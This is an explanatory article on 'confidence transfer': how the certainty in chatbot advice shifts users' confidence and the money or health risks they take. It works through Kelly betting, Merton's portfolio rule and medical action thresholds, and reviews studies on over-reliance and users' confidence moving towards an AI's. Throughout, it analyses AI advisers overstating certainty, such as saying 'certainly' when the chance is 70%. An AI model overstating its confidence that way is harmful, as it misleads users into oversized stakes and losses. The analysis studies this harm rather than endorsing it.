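# How confident AI advice affects the risks people take

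## From an adviser's words to a person's stake

Confidence transfer is the process by which an adviser's certainty affects how much risk another person takes. The adviser sounds sure, and the listener grows surer or feels safer, then bets more, invests more or acts sooner. Researchers have studied parts of this process with human advisers for years. It now matters for AI too, because millions of people consult chatbots about decisions involving money and health. These chatbots are built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. If the chatbots express doubt at all, they mostly do so in words rather than percentages.

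Suppose a user with $1,000 to spare wants to bet on tonight's match, and the home side has a 70% chance of winning. One assistant says the home side will probably win, and another says it will certainly win. The user bets $150 after the first answer but $400 after the second. If the home side wins, an examiner who checked only which side each assistant picked would give both the same score.

"Certainly" is the second assistant's *stated confidence*, which is how sure an adviser says or signals it is, through a number, words or tone. The user's *own confidence* is how sure the user is that the judgement or decision is right. *Confidence alignment* is the movement of a person's own confidence towards an adviser's stated confidence. *Confidence transfer* is the longer chain in which stated confidence affects the person's own confidence or sense of safety, which then affects the risk the person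 takes. The $150 and the $400 are *stakes*, meaning whatever someone puts at risk on a decision. A stake can be money on a bet, a share of savings in an investment, or a person's health when they act or delay.

The *warranted stake* is what the user would bet if they knew the true figure of 70% and their attitude to risk stayed the same. If that is $150, the $400 bet is $250 too large, even if the user wins. *Amplification* is the part of a stake above the warranted stake that comes from how confident the advice sounded. If the word "certainly" caused all of the excess, amplification is the full $250.

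*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated adviser gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. One match cannot show whether an adviser is calibrated. But an assistant that says "certainly" whenever the chance is 70% will be wrong about three times in ten, and its user will lose $400 each time. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice when the person would have done better without it. The $400 bet was not over-reliance, since the tip was right, so a study that counts only over-reliance would miss it.

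An *assistance effect* occurs when a user bets more merely because an assistant is there to help, whatever it answers. *Felt risk* is how dangerous the bet seems to the user, as distinct from how variable its outcomes are. A breezy reply can lower felt risk without changing the odds. Some decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a pain, require a yes or no instead of an amount. These depend on the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. A *robo-adviser* is software that recommends or manages an investment portfolio by rule, usually after a questionnaire. It gives the user an allocation, with far less conversation than a chatbot.

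### The chain, link by link

stated confidence → what the user hears → own confidence → stake → outcome

An adviser's words lose precision at the first step, when a person interprets them as a probability. People use and read "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). The same expression also sounds likelier when the event is common and, with base rates held equal, when its consequences are severe. A "possible" tumour can therefore sound likelier than an equally common but harmless lump.

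Chatbots interpret some of these words differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions and compared the results with human averages from 20 earlier studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers than people for the words in between, with the largest gap on "possible" (about 51 versus 37). The test used bare words, with no topic or speaker, so it is only a rough guide to real conversations. Still, it suggests that claims of certainty mean nearly the same thing to chatbots and people, while hedges are more easily misunderstood. In work by Steyvers and colleagues, which the paper cites, longer explanations also made users more confident in an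 answer, whether or not the model was accurate.

In the second step, what the user hears changes what the user believes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone, then with a model whose stated confidence averaged about 80%, then alone again. Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the model's while they worked with it and stayed closer afterwards, but their accuracy did not change. Every group worked with the same model at the same average confidence, so the experiment cannot show how a model with lower stated confidence would have affected them.

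People's confidence in their own answers can also rise sharply when nobody manipulates how sure the advice sounds. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only whether people could get AI advice and whether money depended on the answer. The questions were about minor visual details in films, chosen so that the advice would usually be wrong. In one of the five experiments, some participants won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Because the gain and loss were equal, answering was better than declining only if the chance of being right exceeded one half, which is the action threshold in this game. Access to the AI raised these participants' average confidence from 37.7 to 73.5 and cut the share of questions they declined from 21% to 2%, although they were right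 only about one time in six.

Those people were behaving sensibly given how confident they were. Their confidence of 73.5, read as a percentage, was comfortably above the threshold. Their mistake came earlier, when a wrong answer made them sure. The participants without AI behaved more oddly, because they reported confidence of 37.7 and still answered about four in five questions. People's own confidence therefore does not determine what they do.

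That looseness is a problem for the third arrow, from a person's own confidence to their stake. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured the stake directly. Participants saw a simulated system's answers and stated confidence, judged whether each answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on that judgement. The study used bets instead of questionnaires partly because what people report differs from what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference. Participants made a donation decision with real consequences after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not vary across the three conditions. Finding an adviser convincing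 is not quite the same as becoming more confident oneself, and a donation is not a gamble, so this result doesn't prove that confidence has no effect on bets, but it is a good reason not to treat ratings as a substitute for stakes.

In the last step, luck helps determine the outcome, which then affects how the user takes the next piece of advice. In a betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants who had just seen five confidently wrong answers in a row bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that had seen only calibrated answers. The game showed participants whether the answer was right after every bet, while a person who asks a chatbot about a pension may wait decades to find out.

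### Four ways advice can raise risk

Advice can affect how much risk a person takes by recommending the risky option, making them surer of a belief, making the risk feel smaller, or letting them feel less responsible for the choice. Only the effect on belief inherently depends on the adviser's stated confidence.

An adviser can recommend a risk without saying how likely it is to pay off. In *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2023) had 113 adolescents play a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon could earn more points or burst it. On-screen avatars either urged the players on or told them to slow down. Players took more risk when urged on than when cautioned, but only the cautious avatars clearly changed how they played compared with playing alone. The earlier experiment on which this study was modelled, by Hanoch and colleagues,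 did find that undergraduates took more risk when a robot encouraged them to. Neither result is evidence about the effect of stated confidence.

The football bet is an example of the effect on belief. The user hears "certainly", puts the home side's chance nearer to 100%, and sizes the bet accordingly.

A user can feel less at risk without changing their estimate of the odds. In July 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. Someone who believes they are protected may invest more without changing what they expect the market to do. An assistant's tone could also affect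 how risky an investment feels, but people can be mistaken about compensation even when the chatbot doesn't sound confident.

The assistance effect may work through people's faith in their own skill as much as through felt risk. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, fitted 30 people with electrodes and told them that an inaudible sound would sharpen their thinking during a card game, but played no sound. Participants who expected more improvement took more risk under the sham system. The sample was small and the effect depended on participants' expectations, but the device gave no advice, so confident wording cannot explain the result.

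There is less evidence on responsibility, and the closest study concerns human experts. Engelmann, Capra and colleagues (2009), in *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically "Offloads" Financial Decision-Making under Risk*, scanned people's brains while they chose between a sure payment and a lottery, with or without an expert's recommendation on the screen. By "offloading" they mean handing over the mental work of deciding. Brain activity during a choice does not establish whether people also feel less responsible for a loss.

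Studies often mix these influences. One of the avatars' lines in the balloon game was "don't be afraid", which both recommends another pump and reassures the player. Any comparison of people who have an AI adviser with people who have none mixes even more, because the recommendation, the certainty, the reassurance and the mere presence of help all arrive together. To isolate the effect of stated confidence, an experimenter has to keep the tip and the odds fixed and change only how sure the adviser sounds, as in the football example.

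### When a larger stake is the right one

Good information should lead people to raise some stakes, so taking more risk after advice is not in itself an error. If the user in the example had known nothing about football, they might have bet nothing without advice, and betting $150 at favourable odds would have been an improvement.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts seeking financial advice, put such prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the replies throughout their lives. Almost everyone in the simulation ended up owning shares, mostly through diversified funds. Anyone who now holds only cash would be putting a much larger share of their savings at risk. A researcher who recorded only that people took more risk after consulting the AI would count this as harm, even though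 it is an improvement under the standard economic theory of saving over a lifetime.

Too little stated confidence can lower people's earnings too. Dhuliawala and colleagues also showed some participants five correct answers with low stated confidence. In the rounds that followed, those participants earned about 4.2 cents a round, compared with 4.0 for the group that had seen confident errors and 5.2 for the group that had seen neither. The sums are tiny and the system was a simulation, but an assistant that hedged everything would not have been the safe choice in that game.

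### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people use AI for personal finance vary widely by source. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a figure of around half of adults in the US and the UK, from the bank Lloyds Banking Group and the market-research company J.D. Power. *AI Consumer Research*, from the UK regulator the FCA, reports that only 16% of 5,026 UK adults with a bank account, surveyed by Yonder in April 2026, were using AI for at least one personal-finance task.

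*Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI, or roughly one adult in seven. Gallup, a polling company, ran the survey with Edward Jones, a financial-services firm. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) reports that the survey covered 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, and that about a quarter of the Gen Z and millennial guidance-seekers had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers.

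Health questions are more common. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is an everyday action threshold. The *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), by the health-policy organisation KFF, found that 29% of US adults turned to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of those monthly users, 69% felt confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, compared with 51% of people who used AI for this less often or never.

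People who ask AI for financial advice do not always follow it. Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that little is known about whether people act on the advice they get. The FCA survey partly answers this question. Of the people using AI for personal finance, 61% ask it to suggest what they should do. Among those who had used it when shopping for a financial product, between 14% and 25%, depending on the product, said they followed the suggestion, and most compared it with other information first. The FCA's *The Mills Review* reports that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, with the strongest demand in debt advice, pensions and investments, where mistakes cost most.

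## How much a stake should rise with confidence

Deciding how much to stake at a given probability requires a rule for turning that probability into an amount. Different rules suit repeated bets, investment portfolios and yes-or-no decisions such as whether to treat a patient. The same overstatement of the probability does much more harm under some rules than under others.

### Repeated bets and the Kelly rule

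John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, studied a gambler who gets advance tips on baseball games over an unreliable wire. The tips are useful but sometimes wrong, much like an AI adviser's. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, first took games at even odds, where a win pays as much as a loss costs. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but a gambler who carries on doing so is certain to go broke. Kelly therefore had the gambler bet a fixed fraction *f* of whatever money was left. Each win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and each loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so after *W* wins and *L* losses:

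money = starting money × (1 + *f*)^*W* × (1 − *f*)^*L*

Over a long run the share of wins settles at *p*, the true chance of winning. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by the number of bets gives the growth per bet:

growth = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

Growth is highest where *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which simplifies to *f* = 2*p* − 1. If the true chance is 55%, this formula gives a stake of 10% of the gambler's money, and growth is about 0.5% per bet. After 100 bets with the expected 55 wins, $1,000 becomes about $1,650.

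Now suppose an adviser picks the same sides but says each has a 65% chance. The gambler stakes 30%. The true chance is still 55%, so growth is about −1.6% per bet. After the same 55 wins and 45 losses, the $1,000 has shrunk to about $200. If the 10% stake was warranted, the other 20 percentage points of the stake are amplification.

Average winnings would not show this loss. Each 30% bet has an expected profit of 3% of the gambler's money, so the average across a very large number of such gamblers would be about 19 times the starting sum after 100 bets. A few extraordinarily lucky gamblers would hold most of the money, while the typical gambler would have lost four-fifths of the starting sum.

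The gambler cannot find the mistake by checking the arithmetic either. To someone who believes the 65%, staking 30% should grow their money by about 4.6% per bet, turning $1,000 into nearly $100,000 after 100 bets, and the correct 10% stake looks too small. Sharma (2026), in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*, proves the same thing for investors who trade continuously. Under the mistaken belief that makes a wrong portfolio optimal, that portfolio appears to beat the one that is really best. Someone who accepts the adviser's number and reasons correctly from it will be more committed to the error.

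A gambler who follows an adviser and stakes by Kelly's formula gains in the long run only if the adviser's estimate is closer to the truth than the bookmaker's. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) restates the growth rate as the distance of the bookmaker's estimate from the truth minus the distance of the gambler's. (Distance here is relative entropy, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.) At even odds the bookmaker's implied estimate is 50%, five points from the true 55%, while the adviser's 65% is ten points away. The growth rate is therefore negative, even though the adviser picked the right side.

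For other odds, Kelly's method gives a stake of (*p* − *x*)/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the chance at which the bookmaker's price would be fair. Suppose the price on the football match implies a 65% chance of a home win. A true chance of 70% then justifies staking about 14% of the user's $1,000, close to the $150 in the example. The $400 bet would be right only if the true chance were 79%.

The rule assumes that the gambler can reinvest winnings and vary the size of each bet, and will play for a long time. Kelly himself described an exception, a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. Laboratory games with a small fixed limit on each bet, such as the ten-cent limit used by Dhuliawala and colleagues, are closer to this case than to the one the rule assumes.

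### When overstatement costs more than understatement

The table shows the results when the true chance is always 55% but the adviser states a different one. The user either bets at even odds on the side the adviser picked or declines.

| Stated chance | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical result of $1,000 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | none | 0 | $1,000 |
| 52.5% | 5% | +0.38% | $1,455 |
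| 55% | 10% | +0.50% | $1,650 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | $990 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.62% | $200 |
| 75% | 50% | −8.89% | 14 cents |

Staking slightly too much or too little has little effect on growth. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) shows that growth near the best stake falls with the square of the error, so staking 12% instead of 10% barely reduces it. But understating the chance by five points loses the user the whole gain, and overstating it by five has almost exactly the same effect.

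Beyond that point, overestimating the chance does more harm than underestimating it. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) closely approximate growth for chances near 50% as 2(*d*² − *e*²), where *d* is the true chance minus one half and *e* is the amount by which the user overestimates it. More pessimism from an adviser does no further harm once the user has been persuaded not to bet, but more optimism keeps raising the stake, and doubling the overestimate quadruples the growth lost to it. When the real advantage is small, as it usually is against a competent bookmaker, a slight exaggeration is enough to make growth negative.

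This protection holds only if the user can decline the bet but can't take the other side. A user who is told the chance is 45% and can bet on the other side would stake 10% on it and lose about 1.5% per bet, nearly as much as the person told 65%. Declining a very good bet can also be expensive. At even odds and a true chance of 70%, a user who declines because of the adviser gives up growth of about 8% per bet.

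Users could protect themselves by discounting the adviser's confidence. Aldous and Bruss looked briefly at whether a gambler who knows the typical size of the errors in the probability estimates should adjust for them, and found it hard to improve on the unadjusted Kelly rule. But the estimates in their analysis were as likely to be too low as too high. If an adviser is consistently too sure, a user can correct for this with a record of its past answers and their outcomes. If only 55% of the tips it rates at 65% win, the user can read 65% as 55%. Few people who occasionally ask a chatbot about money have such a record.

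### The risky share of a portfolio

Investors mostly decide how to divide their savings between risky and safe assets. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived a rule for the share to put in the risky asset:

risky share = excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

Excess return is how much more the risky asset earns on average than the safe one. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. Risk aversion is a number that is higher for more cautious people. Merton assumed that returns follow a random walk with a known average and variance, that the investor can adjust the portfolio continuously, and that wealth does not change how the investor feels about a given percentage loss. Under these assumptions, the best share is the same at every level of wealth and every age.

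The investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) works through an example with an excess return of 4% a year, a standard deviation of 16% and a risk aversion of 3. Merton's rule gives a stake of 0.04/(3 × 0.16²), or 52% of the investor's wealth. With a risk aversion of 1, the rule becomes the continuous version of Kelly's, and an investor would borrow to hold 156%. Haghani and Dewey (2017) point out in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that most people are more cautious than that. For them, the full Kelly stake is above the warranted stake.

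An adviser can raise the risky share by sounding sure of a high return or by sounding sure that returns will not vary much. The second has a proportionally larger effect. If the adviser persuades the investor in the example to expect an excess return of 5% instead of 4%, the share rises from 52% to 65%. If the adviser instead halves the standard deviation the investor expects, from 16% to 8%, the share quadruples to 208%. Cutting it by just a tenth has nearly the same effect as the extra point of return. An adviser who predicts "steady growth with little downside" can therefore justify a much larger investment without forecasting higher returns. Trust in an adviser may also raise the share by making the investment feel less risky.

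An investor at 208% has borrowed more than their savings. If the market's standard deviation is really 16%, a fall of three standard deviations, or 48%, would wipe them out unless they sold on the way down, while an investor at 52% would lose a quarter of their wealth. Someone who cannot borrow would stop at 100%, which limits the damage much as being able only to decline limits the damage from pessimism.

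### The threshold for acting

A patient cannot take 30% of an operation. For decisions like this, confidence matters only if it moves the probability across a threshold. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *C* the harm of treating someone who does not. If the chance of disease is *p*, treatment has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. Treating is better when:

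*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

This is the action threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer brought into medicine in the 1970s. The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal, as in the film quiz. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on the lung.

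Suppose the treatment threshold is 10% and the patient's true chance of disease is 4%. If an assistant says 8%, it doubles the true figure, but the patient still goes untreated, as they should. If it says 12%, the patient gets a treatment they should not have had. If it says 60%, the treatment and the expected harm are the same as at 12%. Exaggerating further above the threshold therefore adds no expected harm, whereas under the Kelly rule every extra point of exaggeration makes the loss worse.

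Aldous and Bruss calculate the loss from crossing the threshold with the example of a couple choosing between an outdoor and an indoor wedding venue months before they can know the weather. When an error leads to the wrong choice, the loss is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by a constant, which is *B* + *C* in the medical case. A small error can reverse a decision only when the true probability is close to the threshold, so the loss is small on average. The largest losses occur when the true probability is far from the threshold and the adviser moves the user across it.

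Understating the chance is the safer error in betting, but under this formula it can be the more dangerous one. If *C* is 1 and *B* is 9, the threshold is 10%. Treating a patient whose true chance of illness is 4% then has an expected loss of 0.6, while failing to treat a patient whose true chance is 30%, because an assistant said 8%, has an expected loss of 2. Treating someone who is certainly well has a loss of 1, and leaving someone who is certainly ill untreated has a loss of 9. Declining treatment, like declining a bet, only forgoes a gain, but that gain may be a cure. For a toxic treatment with a threshold of 90%, overstating the chance is again the more dangerous error.

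The simple formula applies when no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows that when a test is available, there are two thresholds. A doctor should do nothing below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Too much confidence in either direction can then lead the doctor to skip a useful test. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds that the formula fails when the disease is defined by the very event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as another blood clot, because the calculation then counts that event twice. It also lets patients weigh the harms of treatment more or less heavily than the harms of disease, so two patients who hear the same probability can make different choices without either being wrong.

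### How people bet when they know the odds

People often break these rules even when nobody exaggerates the odds. Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players kept whatever they had at the end, up to $250, but they learned of that limit only when a bet could take them to it.

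The Kelly stake was 20% of the player's money on heads every time. The average bet was 15%, but individual players switched between tiny bets and huge ones. Eighteen people bet everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. 28% of players went bust and only 21% reached the maximum. In the researchers' simulations, anyone who steadily bet between 10% and 20% on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum.

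The Kelly rule is an imperfect benchmark for this game. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge that the limit on winnings changes the best strategy, and that $25 was hardly anyone's entire wealth, which would justify bolder play. Neither point can justify betting on tails. Most players did not distrust the coin either, since three-quarters of those who answered the question afterwards believed that it favoured heads as stated. So people who understand an accurate probability may still choose a bad stake. An experimenter who sees a reckless bet after confident advice cannot assume that the advice caused it, because some people would have bet recklessly anyway.

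Doctors in a small study were more orderly but still departed from the threshold formula. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases that included the benefits and harms of treatment, and told them the rule. In each of three cases about a possible clot in the lung, the chance of a clot was 50%. When the benefits were large compared with the harms, all the participants chose treatment. When the harms were greater, only 39% did, although the formula still favoured treatment. In that case, the doctors gave about equal weight to the regret of failing to help and the regret of harming needlessly, which puts their personal threshold at around 50%, the same as the stated chance of a clot. Much of their departure from the formula may therefore reflect a different view of the harms.

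Extra information does not help much if people cannot tell when to rely on it. In an experiment described in Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), 118 young adults with financial training each got $50 to trade shares and bonds after seeing the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal*, with the market prices blacked out. They guessed the direction of prices correctly in 51.5% of trades. About 45% lost money and 16% went bust, and their bets were no larger on the days when they were more often right. Five veteran traders were right 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and more than doubled their money on average. Results from five hand-picked people are weak evidence about expertise in general, and nobody recorded how sure the players felt before each trade. But the younger group's losses were partly due to bet size. Elm Wealth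 calculates that steady, moderate stakes on the same guesses would have earned 10% on average, instead of 3%, with no one going bust.

With their own savings, investors tend to err in the other direction and respond too little. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, matched more than 46,000 survey responses from clients of the investment company Vanguard with those clients' holdings. Investors who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year had only 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares, about a tenth of the difference that standard versions of Merton's rule predict. How variable investors expected returns to be had little to do with what they held, so the quadrupling in the formula is a poor forecast of the effect a reassuring adviser would have. Investors' estimates of the chance of a crash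 predicted their holdings better. Changes in belief predicted what investors did when they traded but not when they traded, so advice could change an investor's mind long before it changed their portfolio.

Investors who were surer of their own forecasts, however, acted on them more strongly. Those who were confident, paid attention to their accounts, traded often and held tax-advantaged accounts responded about three times as much as the average investor, close to what the standard models predict. An adviser who made people surer might therefore raise their stakes even without changing their forecast of returns. Giglio and colleagues observed existing differences between investors and did not make anyone more confident, so their data cannot show whether that would happen.

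## When an adviser's certainty becomes the user's own

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying whether confident advisers influence people more. Much of their work concerns the *confidence heuristic*, the habit of taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The habit is often sensible, because people who know a subject well tend to sound surer about it. It fails when an adviser sounds sure for another reason, such as wanting to make a sale.

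### Confident advisers who are wrong

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, describe conflicting earlier findings. Price and Stone had people compare two stock-market forecasters who always picked the same direction. When one put the chance of a rise at 65%, the other would say 80%, and people preferred the one who exaggerated. Tenney and colleagues had people judge eyewitnesses in hypothetical cases and found that a mistake damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's.

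To find out when each pattern holds, Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and then revised their own. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body photograph. The adviser was about 95% confident for some participants and about 30% confident for others. Each adviser was either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row.

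When participants learned the true weight after each photograph, an adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved towards the adviser's estimates, whether the adviser was accurate or not. On average, they moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's estimates and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate adviser's. Among advisers who were repeatedly wrong, participants rated confident ones as less credible than unsure ones.

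In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants never learned the true weights. They moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, whether or not the adviser was right. Another group could check how accurate the adviser was, but had to give up a ticket in the prize draw each time. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Among people who never checked, the confident adviser moved estimates about twice as far as the unsure one (83% against 42%). Among those who did check, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved, although people who choose to check may differ from those who don't. Confidence therefore gave advisers more influence and discouraged people from checking whether they were wrong.

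Participants' ratings of their advisers did not reflect how much the advisers influenced them. People who received no feedback rated a confident, accurate adviser 3.54, while people who had seen the same adviser's results gave a rating of 4.41. Both groups moved their own estimates about equally far towards the adviser's.

Feedback protected people in this experiment partly because the errors were so obvious. An adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row is easy to spot. But the forecaster who said 80% instead of 65% was on the right side as often as the more careful one, so their records of hits and misses looked the same. Similarly, the gambler whose adviser says 65% when the truth is 55% would need about 100 results to be reasonably sure that the tips were winning less often than the adviser said.

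### Advice that admits uncertainty

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people to test whether advisers lose influence when they admit doubt. Participants forecast sports scores, the number of US Covid-19 deaths or other people's preferences, and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some saw only the guess, for instance that two teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the experiments, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's for a cash bonus.

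Adding a range to the adviser's forecast made people about three percentage points more likely to choose it. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 experiments and statistically significant in seven. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the 12, so the result applies to some machine advice, though none of the advisers was a chatbot.

This is compatible with what happened to the unsure advisers in the weight-guessing game. An adviser who is 30% sure of an estimate is saying that it is probably wrong, while one who gives a 75% range is saying that the answer probably lies within it. Gaertig and Simmons also compared the range with a bare number, which makes no claim to certainty, so their experiments cannot show whether a range would persuade people more than the word "certainly". A narrower range was no more persuasive than a wider one. When people forecast others' preferences,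 41% of choices went to the adviser who gave a range, whether it was a 75% range or a wider 95% one, and 35% went to the adviser who gave no range.

A range, unlike a single number, also lets people check whether their own forecast is reasonable enough to keep. In the Covid-19 experiment, people whose first forecast fell outside the model's range moved 56% of the way towards its best guess, compared with 49% for similar people who saw no range. Those whose first forecast fell inside the range moved 37% of the way, compared with 43% for similar people who saw no range. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the main analysis, but it is plausible.

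In one of the experiments, people also rated how accurate they thought each forecast was. Adding a range to the adviser's forecast made them rate it as more accurate but didn't change how they rated their own. An adviser can evidently persuade people to give up an answer without changing how sure they were of it.

### Confidence that outlasts the AI

Confidence can also spread from person to person. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which pairs working on the same visual task came to report similar levels of confidence, even when one partner was more accurate. In later work, the similarity persisted when the partners went back to working alone.

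They looked for the same effect with an AI in an income-prediction experiment. Participants made 40 predictions at each of three stages, and were right 64% of the time on their own. The model was right on 32 of its 40 predictions and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to perfectly calibrated. The researchers measured the gap between that 80.4% and each person's average confidence in their own predictions. People stated their confidence before seeing the model's answer to the same question. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations while people worked with the model, and was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start after they stopped using it.

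Half the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. Among those who got no feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations and was still 0.41 smaller after the model was removed. Among those who got feedback, it shrank by 0.32, and the difference that remained afterwards (0.18) was no longer statistically significant. The results did not clearly differ by whether the model advised people, worked with them as an equal partner, or made the decisions itself while they watched.

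These figures do not show that the model's confidence caused the change, because its average was the same for everyone and no group made all its predictions without a model. Participants may simply have become more confident with practice. Even while working with the model, 245 of the 270 were less confident than it was, so almost anything that raised people's confidence would have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues reply that some people who began more confident than the model became less so. That does suggest a pull towards the model's level, but people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even with no AI involved.

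The researchers did assign feedback at random, which makes that comparison stronger. But feedback pulls people towards their own accuracy of 64%, which for most of them means away from 80%. It would have done this even if the model's confidence had no influence.

If people's confidence does move towards the model's, the harm depends on whether they become surer of answers they reach with its advice or of answers they reach alone. When the model served as an adviser, people's average confidence was about eight points from the model's for their first answers and about three points for their final answers. Much of that movement was justified, because 88% of the final answers matched the model's, and the model was right 80% of the time. Extra confidence in answers people reach alone is harder to justify, because those answers did not become more accurate. Suppose someone who is right 64% of the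 time came to feel 80% sure and bet at even odds by Kelly's rule. They would stake 60% of their money instead of 28%, and growth of about 4% per bet would become a loss of about 3%. People in this experiment did not bet, unlike those in the gambling tasks with machine advisers.

Greater confidence might also make people less willing to listen to the AI. Among people the model advised, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly were more likely to reject its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. The researchers suggest that most of these people had become surer of their own answers and so deferred less. The link is only a correlation, but if this explanation is right, a study that measured only over-reliance would show an improvement even though people were making more mistakes.

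### An answer in place of "I don't know"

Confidence rose much more in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues. They ran five versions of the quiz on a total of 3,132 people, using the same six questions in each. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer without AI and with it.

| Experiment | People | How the AI's answer appeared | Nothing at stake | Ten cents won or lost |
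|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | on request | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| 1b | 310 | on request | 44% → 3% | not tested |
| 2 | 812 | on request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | on request | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

With nothing at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it only 9.2%. The people with AI got fewer right despite answering more, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. Only Experiment 2 measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Those averages include declined questions, but this explains little of the difference. Even if every declined question had been rated zero, average confidence on the answered questions in the group without AI would have been only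 about 36.

Putting money at stake made people a little more careful. In experiment 2 they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in experiment 3 on 4.5 instead of 5.3. People with AI were right 14% to 17% of the time when money was at stake, up from 7% to 11%, but still much less often than people without it. Their confidence hardly changed. Money had a similarly small effect whether or not people had AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that it would do less to bring back "I don't know" when AI was available.

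In experiment 2, even people without AI seldom said "I don't know". The researchers suspected that having to rate their confidence in every answer encouraged people to guess. They dropped the ratings from the later experiments, and people without AI again said "I don't know" more often. The only confidence figures therefore come from people who were unusually willing to guess.

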